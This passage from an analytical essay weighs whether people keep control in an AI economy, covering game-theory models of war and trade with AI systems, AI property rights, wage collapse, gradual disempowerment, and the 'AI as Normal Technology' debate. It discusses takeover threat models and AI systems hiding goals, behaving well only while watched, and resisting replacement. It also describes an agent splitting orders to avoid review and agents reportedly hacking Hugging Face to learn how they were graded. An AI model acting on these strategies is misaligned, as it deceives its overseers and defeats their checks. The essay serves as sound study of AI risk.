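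The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact sizes. Barnett's claim that war is rarely worthwhile means that a one-sided attack brings less than the 3,000 each side gets from peace. If so, neither side would want to break the peace, with or without new rights, although either might still strike first out of fear. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

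### How trade changes the game

One proposal for avoiding war between people and AI systems is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a day of computing time in return for work on a vaccine.

Without a court, even a small deal is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would like to take the goods and not pay. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, a successful cheat gets 5 and an honest trade gives each side 3. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, so both sides keep their word. An attack still brings 5,000, but it can happen only once and it ends all trade. After 1,667 trades at 3 apiece, each side has 5,001. The game then looks like this:

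| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein overstate their result when they write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade would bring each side 6,000 in total, an AI system that thinks people are more likely than not to attack would do better to attack them first. Rights make peace possible in this model, but each side must also expect the other to keep it.

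AI systems also need to expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein count future gains at full value and say that discounting them would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if trading has a chance *q* of ending after each deal, the expected total is 3/*q*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, an AI system would have to expect to keep trading for more than four and a half years. Few leading models last that long, so contract rights would do little for a model with no protection against replacement.

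There is some evidence from human history that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, neither group was about to become better than the other at every kind of work.

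Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that rights would also give AI systems less reason to deceive people. A misaligned system that expects to be deleted if anyone discovers its goals will hide them, but it might admit to them if it could openly earn a living.

### Assadi's argument from shared rules

In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace lasts only while people have something to sell. Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that people could be safe even if they did no useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends. Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies.

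Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take the property of Alaskans, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and Alaska could not win a war against them. His main answer is that everybody else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. AI systems with savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

He describes the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917 as a warning. He said on the podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Some of that damage came from the Russian Civil War.

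Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi in episode 48 of AXRP, objected that AI systems could draw a clear line between those who produce something and those who don't, so taking property from people who do no work wouldn't discourage any of the workers. Assadi replied that today's useful AI systems will one day be obsolete and will then be living on their savings, as people are. He said a rule that only workers may eat is bad for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point".

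This reply works only if AI systems expect to become obsolete and can't easily prevent it. Filan thought it might be much easier to upgrade an AI system than a person. AI systems might also learn to build successors that share their goals and can be trusted to look after them. They would then have little to fear from a rule that hurt only the obsolete, and people might be the only group that still needed protection from it.

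Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules, or if they agree to keep property rights only for themselves. His worst example is Tasmania, where British settlers met a small, isolated population in the 19th century and took everything. He concludes that people would be safest if AI systems joined the economy gradually. He put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at only 5 to 10%, but he wrote that before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

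The Alaska example also supports only the claim that people would not lose everything. States routinely tax property and restrict its use without scaring investors away. AI systems with enough political influence could do the same to human wealth, taking a few per cent a year, while keeping their own property secure.

### Trade that benefits both sides and still leaves people hungry

Salib and Goldstein think that human work could stay valuable long after AI systems are better at all of it. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain if each does the work for which it gives up least. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may gain by hiring an accountant even if she could do her taxes faster than he can, because she can spend that time on billable work.

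Suppose AI systems do research and need somebody to repair their servers. They are better than people at both jobs:

| Output of one hour | Research | Or repairs | Research given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on one set of chips | $12 | 6 | $2.00 |
| Person | $1 | 2 | $0.50 |

Any price between $0.50 and $2 a repair benefits both sides. At $1.25, a person who makes 16 repairs in an eight-hour day earns $20 instead of $8 from research. The AI system pays $20 for repairs it would have had to give up $32 of research to make itself, so each side gains $12. But if a day's food costs $40, the person can't live on this wage, or even on the $32 they would earn at $2 a repair, the most the AI system would pay.

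Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage means people are better off trading than not, but doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on LessWrong, compares people to horses. We still keep some horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful because chips may stay scarce. If an hour on the chips produced $120 of research, the AI system would pay a person up to $20 a repair, and the person could earn as much as $320 a day. People don't need chips to survive, so a shortage of them makes human labour more valuable. A shortage of energy would have the opposite effect, because people and AI systems both need it. Salib and Goldstein write that AI systems would then have a strong incentive to take all the energy and "let humans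 starve in the dark".

Barnett's own argument about wages starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y* = *T* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ, where *T* is technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to *T* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ. If *a* is 0.6 and AI systems multiply the supply of labour by 100, wages fall by 84% when nothing else changes. AI systems would also build factories and improve technology, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for years as a result. But the supply of land is fixed. If *b* is 0.3, with land accounting for the remaining 0.1, multiplying both labour and capital by 100 lowers wages by 37%, and technology would have to improve by 58% to offset the fall. Barnett expects technology to eventually reach physical limits. He guessed a one-in-three chance of wages falling below the cost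 of survival within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

*What about the horses*, a reply to Barnett, argues that people can use new technology in ways horses could not, and that they are not perfect substitutes for AI systems. It also argues that people will own the AI systems and spend the profits on things other people make, but this would not hold if AI systems owned themselves and kept their wages. Barnett stresses that people could live well on dividends, welfare or charity even if their wages collapsed. But giving AI systems the right to their earnings would take away what might be people's largest source of dividends.

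### Lawful but not voluntary

Food could become expensive without anyone breaking a law. A reader asked Barnett about AI systems that buy farmland for other uses until large numbers of people can no longer feed themselves. For example, a farmer might make $500 a year from a hectare of wheat. An AI-run company could make $5,000 a year by covering it with solar panels, so it offers a price that no other farmer can match. The farmer and the neighbours happily sell. After enough of these sales, bread costs more than a warehouse worker in the nearest town can pay, even though the worker had no land to sell and never agreed to the sales.

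Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pressed Barnett on this in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He wrote that "lawful and peaceful" does not mean "voluntary". In one of his deliberately extreme examples, AI systems bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with factories and boil the seas. Barnett answered that he would call this violent and unlawful, since it involved bribes. Kokotajlo told him to replace the bribes with legal lobbying. Barnett had already conceded that his argument about the costs of war did not address a peaceful takeover in which people hand over control.

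The farmland case is harder for Barnett to answer than the boiling oceans case, because it requires no bribes or lobbying. His moral claim rests on trade being voluntary, and each farmland sale is voluntary. The harm falls on people outside the sales, as it often does with pollution. Governments could protect farmland, tax its new owners or pay for people's food. But by then the new owners might be the richest lobby in the country, and they could legally oppose these measures.

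## The view that people could lose control without any plot

The farmers who sold their wheat fields to solar companies, and the companies that bought them, were only trying to make money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their whole civilisation in much the same way. Companies, governments and ordinary people would keep choosing AI over human workers, officials and friends because it is cheaper or better, until nobody could steer the result. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and AI improved without sudden jumps.

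### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't run without people. A factory owner who despises the workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a dictator has to feed the soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

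In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. So most of the money goes to people for their work and returns to companies when people buy things. If AI systems do the work, people lose their wages, and unless they get money some other way, companies no longer have a reason to make what people want.

Being needed has never guaranteed people decent treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves and still abused them. Being needed helps people most when they can refuse to work, pay or fight, but even when they can't, it gives the powerful a reason to keep them alive.

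### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, people would lose control mainly because of competition. A company that has people check every decision its AI systems make will be slower than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for agents. People may stop training for a job years before AI can do it. For example, students may decide against a long medical training if AI might be reading the scans by the time they finish. Fewer people would then be able to do the job, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

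David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that comparative advantage might not keep people in work. Companies don't hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because it is illegal and they would be more trouble than they are worth. Adults could end up in the same position, he said, and putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would then look irresponsible.

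This needn't be gradual everywhere. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how firms combine people and AI. Under some conditions in the model, firms shed people gradually as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can put the all-human firms out of business at once.

The argument about culture draws on evolution. Ideas spread when people copy them, so an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and died out, partly because of a crusade against them. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most ideas, an idea could spread even if it was terrible for people.

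There are already small signs of AI systems shaping culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users and newspapers published the conversations, which became training data, and later models from other companies could play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. In 2025, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, but so many users had grown attached to it that the company brought it back. Duvenaud concedes that these users got what they wanted, but the episode still shows that people will campaign for an AI system to be given resources.

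People who use AI may also outcompete people who don't, before AI systems replace either group. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots disempower their users, considers what happens if the work of these teams of people and AI drifts away from human values but is still faster and cheaper. Important work would then reflect those values less and less, even with a person on every team.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. According to one account that Duvenaud cites, Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed large numbers of trained men. The elites didn't want a more powerful population, but military competition forced them to accept one. If robots do the fighting and taxes on AI companies pay for the government, elites no longer face that pressure. Obedient machines would also follow orders to fire on a crowd, which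 soldiers and police can refuse.

Oil states suggest what a government might be like if it didn't depend on its people's work. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens that AI models process. It argues that governments living off AI revenue would lose interest in their citizens, so they should pass the tax while they still have a reason to. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of countries like Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Duvenaud more accurately describes Saudi Arabia as a place where many people live comfortably on oil money but have very little room to oppose their rulers. He also mentions Norway, which shares its oil wealth and is still a democracy. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and most of its people still work and pay taxes.

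### How each weakens the others

Suppose AI has taken most of the jobs, and voters get their government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the money problem for now. But people have protected themselves from the economy by relying more on the state, which has less reason to listen to them because it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

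The companies would meanwhile have money to spend on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. They could persuade people that insisting on human managers is old-fashioned, or even unfair to AI systems. Voters who believed this would elect governments that removed the remaining limits on automation, which would make the companies richer still.

Each of these links can also help people. A healthy democracy can break up a monopoly, and an angry public can change a law. Kulveit and colleagues show that the damage could spread from one institution to another, but not that it would spread faster than people could repair it. Their best reason to think it would is that all three institutions face the same incentive to replace people at the same time.

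### Getting richer while losing control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

Suppose people earn and spend $99 trillion a year, while AI systems spend another $1 trillion on their own operations, such as chips and power stations for running more AI. The human population stays the same. People's spending grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' spending by 20%.

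| Year | People's spending | AI systems' spending | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $99 trillion | $1 trillion | 99% |
| 20 | $179 trillion | $38 trillion | 82% |
| 30 | $240 trillion | $237 trillion | 50% |
| 40 | $323 trillion | $1,470 trillion | 18% |
| 60 | $583 trillion | $56,000 trillion | 1% |

People get richer every year, and by year 60 they have almost six times as much to spend as at the start, so household incomes alone would not reveal a problem. By then, companies earn about 96 times as much from serving AI systems as from serving people, and they will build, invent and lobby mainly for AI systems. People's share of spending goes to zero as long as AI spending keeps growing faster than theirs, even if the gap opens slowly.

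This becomes absolute disempowerment if both sides need the same scarce things. Suppose food and heating took up 20% of people's income in year 0, and by year 60 competition for land and energy has made them 30 times as expensive. The same food and heating would then cost six times people's year-0 income, slightly more than their whole income in year 60. They might still have superb films and medicines, since AI systems could make those cheaply.

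Disempowerment in culture and politics can also be relative or absolute. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing but gets little notice from the surrounding culture. A country with relative political disempowerment might have little crime and excellent public services, but elections that change almost nothing. If the disempowerment is absolute, the state treats people as a nuisance to manage.

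This loss of control need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic way to get it back. By that definition, the year when people can no longer reverse the decline in their share of spending matters more than the year when that share falls below half.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano described a slow loss of control that he called "going out with a whimper". He argued that machine learning is good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, which can differ from what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting crimes. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers merely convince them that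 it is working. People would fix such problems for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand.

The second half of his essay is closer to a plot. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as that helps them gain it. A war or natural disaster could then cause many automated systems to fail at once, and the influence-seeking ones would stop cooperating. He added that the faster AI progressed, the more he would expect a sudden takeover, so his recent warning about the next three years is less of a reversal than it may seem.

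In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software that advises managers becomes so good that it replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, in building materials, property, construction and electricity, until they can manage without human suppliers. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with little to audit. Their goods are cheap, so it is hard to show in court that they are harming consumers. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

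Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and it ended the same way each time. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant together. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing one company or one AI system might therefore achieve little if competition pushed the others along the same path. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put the chance of people gradually ceding control in a way that leads to extinction at 50%, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040.

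The weak point of his story is that the company boards are supposed to be in charge, yet they let their companies destroy what board members and shareholders need to live. If the software keeps a board happy with each decision while working against the board's interests, it seems misaligned in the ordinary sense, and better alignment might be enough to prevent the disaster.

### When every AI system obeys its owner

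Duvenaud thinks people could lose control even if that problem were solved and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. For example, a video maker who would rather produce long educational programmes might ask an honest AI for advice and learn that clickbait gets more views. All the other video makers would get the same answer from their own obedient assistants, and together they would fill the internet with things that neither they nor their viewers think are worth the time. Duvenaud also points to the world wars, which people could see coming and still failed to prevent.

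Good advice would make it easier to spot such traps and agree on a way out. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that everybody will get such advice. Governments have good reasons to stop AI systems from helping terrorists, and more selfish reasons to stop them from helping people organise very effective protests. They might keep fully loyal systems for themselves and let the public use only restricted ones.

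Duvenaud worries most that an obedient AI makes its owner less dependent on other people. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. In 2022, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and honked their horns for weeks, but in an automated economy they wouldn't have had any trucks to protest with. Citizens living on a state income would also have plenty of time to campaign for bigger payments, and Duvenaud expects governments to restrict their freedoms to keep politics stable. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wasn't sure that competition between countries would be strong enough to force governments to do this, especially while people still had money and wanted to defend their rights. Duvenaud agreed that countries might coordinate in time.

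He thinks people's control of the state will most likely weaken slowly at first, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then end in a coup or something similar.

### Would the owners lose control too?

Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to stage coups, argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the paper doesn't explain how everyone would lose power. If AI systems can't own anything, their owners get all the income from their work. If AI systems earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, or governments can tax the wages at more than 50%. On this view, the money that AI systems spend in the table would belong to human shareholders, who could redirect it whenever they liked.

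Davidson expects power to end up with a few people instead. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were well aligned. They could ask the systems whether they were about to be disempowered, get a truthful answer and, because there are so few of them, agree on a remedy. He guesses that everyone losing control despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

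*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour is naturally spread out, because nobody can accumulate brains, while a few people own most of the capital. Full automation therefore increases inequality unless governments redistribute the gains. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares ways to do this. In its simulations, giving tax revenue directly to citizens reduces inequality most but builds up no public savings. Putting the revenue into a national fund gives the public a lasting stake in the automated economy but reduces inequality less in the near term. The fund might protect people's influence for longer, but the state would control it, so people would still need to control the state.

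Owners may also keep their titles but lose the power that went with them. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how much they collect. Duvenaud uses the monarchy as an example of power slipping away gradually, though that leaves out a good deal of violence. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country. His comparison with the English aristocracy is better. Aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth it created went to other people.

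Human owners would not suffer the same fate merely because AI-run businesses reinvested slightly more of their profits. If the businesses reinvest 99% and people reinvest 95%, at the same rate of return, people's wealth grows about 6,900-fold while the businesses grow 10,000-fold. People's wealth relative to the businesses' therefore falls by less than a third. The gap in growth in the table is much bigger, and would require people to miss out on the best investments or stop deciding what their money is for.

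People might well stop making their own decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI that can only give advice. The AI gains control as the person stops questioning its answers, and those answers influence how soon that happens. A developer who checks before release that no single answer can do much harm could still miss this, because the influence builds up later. The sisters in Rotterdam lost control of their insurance firm this way, and a president or a billionaire could too. Davidson would reply that a truthful adviser would warn them. But in his own attempt at a stronger version of the theory, people come to prefer AI systems that play down such warnings, and companies sell them those systems.

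Davidson also thinks a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, with better AI to help. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of company for AI systems to run, likewise leaves much of the protection against disempowerment to politics. Both positions depend on people noticing the problem while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how complicated new laws are becoming. They also propose requiring human oversight and restricting what AI systems can own, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would gain by evading them and countries by not adopting them.

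### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

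He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. Europe has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its economy and could slow the spread of AI if it wanted to.

Jedlička thinks the biggest disruption might come before AI can replace everyone. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to make people redundant could set those who live off the AI industry against those who expect to lose everything. He calls such a break a "social singularity", and it could slow AI down, split countries onto different paths or lead to violence. He argues that a smooth decline is unlikely, but he doesn't promise a good outcome.

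Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but mainly to explain why AI surveillance and automated police might defeat it. That argument holds only late in the process they describe. In the early stages, police are human, companies still need their staff and a general strike can stop a country. Later, protesters may be angrier but will have much less to withhold. The machine-breakers of 1811 lost even though Britain still needed their labour, so anger alone will not be enough. Countries that slow down may also fall behind those that don't, which is the pressure that worried Kulveit and colleagues.

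## The view that people would stay in charge of an AI economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect competition mostly to keep people involved in the economy's decisions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to push them out. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses will have reason to keep control of AI because it makes too many expensive mistakes when nobody controls it properly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, and expect it to transform the economy over several decades, with people and organisations in control throughout.

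### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and distinguish it from capability. An AI system might be able to run a port better than the port's managers, but it can't move a container until somebody connects it to the cranes. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Many people who fear a takeover assume that very capable systems will end up with power, so they concentrate on giving those systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from getting that much power.

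Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people. They argue that modern humans can do far more than their distant ancestors because of better tools and knowledge, and that AI is another tool. AI on its own should therefore be compared with people who use AI. In chess, a person working with AI adds almost nothing and does best to copy its moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess.

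Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people, replied that evolution had no particular reason to push human brains to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human ability has never depended only on biology. That is a good answer as long as the person still contributes something. But the Rotterdam sisters who sign whatever their AI adviser recommends also work with AI, and they decide no better than the AI would alone.

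### Trust in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems will have to pass many small tests before anyone trusts them with important decisions, and that systems without common sense would never get that far. For example, a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible might take the instruction literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then shut it down and have it redesigned.

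A patient system might behave well on small jobs until it was trusted with a big one, as in the takeover that Greenblatt finds most plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it lying. Still, if a system behaves well because it knows it is being watched, its good record on small jobs is weak evidence of what it would do with a big one.

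Earning trust also takes time. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their plants around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, since safety limited how fast companies could let them learn on real roads. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, recall that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Radiology now has decades of projected growth ahead of it, though nobody has identified a particular skill at which radiologists beat AI. (The journalist Timothy B. Lee adds physical limits to these institutional ones.)

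AI has spread much faster inside the companies that build it than elsewhere, because they need only their own permission to use it. A hospital that wants to automate diagnosis has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, but an AI developer can put ten thousand agents to work on its next model without outside approval. Greenblatt expects the trouble to start inside these companies.

### Supervision as a job

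Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI, including telling it exactly what to do. They see a precedent in factories, where machines took over most manual labour and people now program the machines, watch the line and deal with breakdowns.

They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege" (the security rule that each user gets only the access a task requires) to having a person approve every decision. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think a firm that insisted on such approval would lose out to less careful competitors, unless the person approved decisions without properly checking them.

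Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent places 2,000 orders a day. Checking each one for five minutes would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. If the software holds for review only the 2% of orders that are unusually large or go to a new supplier, one person can check them in three hours and 20 minutes. This catches many mistakes, but an agent could avoid review by splitting a large order into small ones.

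Their prediction also depends on agents continuing to make mistakes. Suppose the supervisor costs $400 a day and catches half of the agent's errors, and each error she misses costs the firm $500. With 2,000 orders a day, she pays for herself only if the agent gets more than eight orders in 10,000 wrong. Once the agent does better than that, the firm saves money by letting her go, even if she was the last employee who understood purchasing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, with regulation reinforcing them. As agents become more reliable, human control would have to depend more on regulation.

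### Permissions in a parallel AI economy

A pump manufacturer run by AI agents would depend on people. It would need a bank account, and the bank would want to know who is behind the company. The foundry that supplies its castings would want someone it could sue over an unpaid bill. Some customers would insist on a safety certificate, which the issuing body could withdraw. An insurer would ask who checks the agents' work, and could charge more or refuse cover if no one does. Because AI systems lack legal personhood, a person or a human-owned company would have to sign for all of this.

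These gatekeepers have good reasons to refuse. A bank may face a large fine if it lets an unsupervised agent launder money, and it earns very little from one more small business account. Self-driving cars show that such pressure can work. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo in large part because regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after safety failures.

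The harms of social media, by contrast, are hard to trace to any one product, and regulators were slow to act. An AI economy could follow either pattern. People notice when a driverless car hits somebody, but it could take them years to notice that purchasing agents at many firms were favouring suppliers controlled by other AI systems.

The harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that existing companies already have all these permissions. If the directors of an ordinary pump maker end up like the Rotterdam sisters, the bank and the insurer still see the same company and directors. The company doesn't have to apply for anything new, so nobody gets a chance to refuse. Requiring permissions would do more to stop an AI system that tried to start a new business, though even that system could use human front men, as Karnofsky suggested.

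Christiano's point about dependence applies to permissions too. A city can take one company's robotaxis off the road because residents can get home another way, but it can't easily remove the agents that run its power grid.

### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team, replies that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, which would end with models so capable that arguments about what AI "can't possibly do" no longer apply. An AI system that could design its own robots or out-plan every regulator might not need the permissions that today's systems need.

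Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would overcome the limits they describe, because an AI system can't learn how a hospital works or get a law changed by redesigning its own software. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that current AI systems should not autonomously control critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. Both wanted outside audits and whistleblower protection, and thought a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous.

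The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI is a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which both sides define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only by learning from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

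Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers much less reassurance about a sudden parallel AI economy than it seems to. They would not insist that people would stay in charge if hundreds of millions of AI workers as good as top professionals appeared in the early 2030s. They argue that AI workers will get that good slowly, if at all, and that people will have decades to build controls. *AI 2027* doubts that even good controls would hold once AI became superhuman, so it puts more weight on solving alignment.

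### Forecasts and events

When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), *AI 2027* forecast that agents would be better than people at virtually every task within two years, which means by about spring 2027. The scenario's timeline was always faster than the team's best guesses. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had a median date of 2028 for strong AGI when the scenario came out and had moved it to 2030 by the time of the joint statement.

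At the end of 2026, few layoffs have been attributed to AI, and most people's jobs look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. AI research looks less normal. In the joint statement, both sides predicted that automating parts of it would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", until strong AGI arrived. METR estimated a doubling in speed at Anthropic, which looks fairly dramatic. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts, the hundreds of results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced this autumn have already proved them wrong.

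Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would affect society slowly even if its capabilities advanced quickly, so fast progress in mathematics doesn't refute them or settle who is right about control. But it does make strong AGI within a decade more likely, and they have said what AGI that soon would mean for their view.

### What the authors changed in 2026

Over the summer, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Nobody had decided to trust the agents with that access, and they took it before the staged process that Narayanan and Kapoor had described could begin.

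The pair responded in September with the essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for more research and better tools for controlling agents, and for standards on how AI companies are organised so that staff use those tools. They think extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but don't expect those methods to be enough for more capable agents. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up if companies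 and governments invest in it.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage they could afford to pay for. It gives them less reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them or leave no court to sue in. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company took civilisation down with it. They also left military AI out of their original analysis, but now list it among the specific risks that need better defences.

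Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support one of their main claims, that dangerous behaviour shows up gradually. The rogue agents were widely publicised when they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is good evidence that people got a warning in 2026, but weaker evidence that they will get one from agents that are better at hiding.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

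In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether misaligned Anthropic models could cause a catastrophe, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

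The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing from it.

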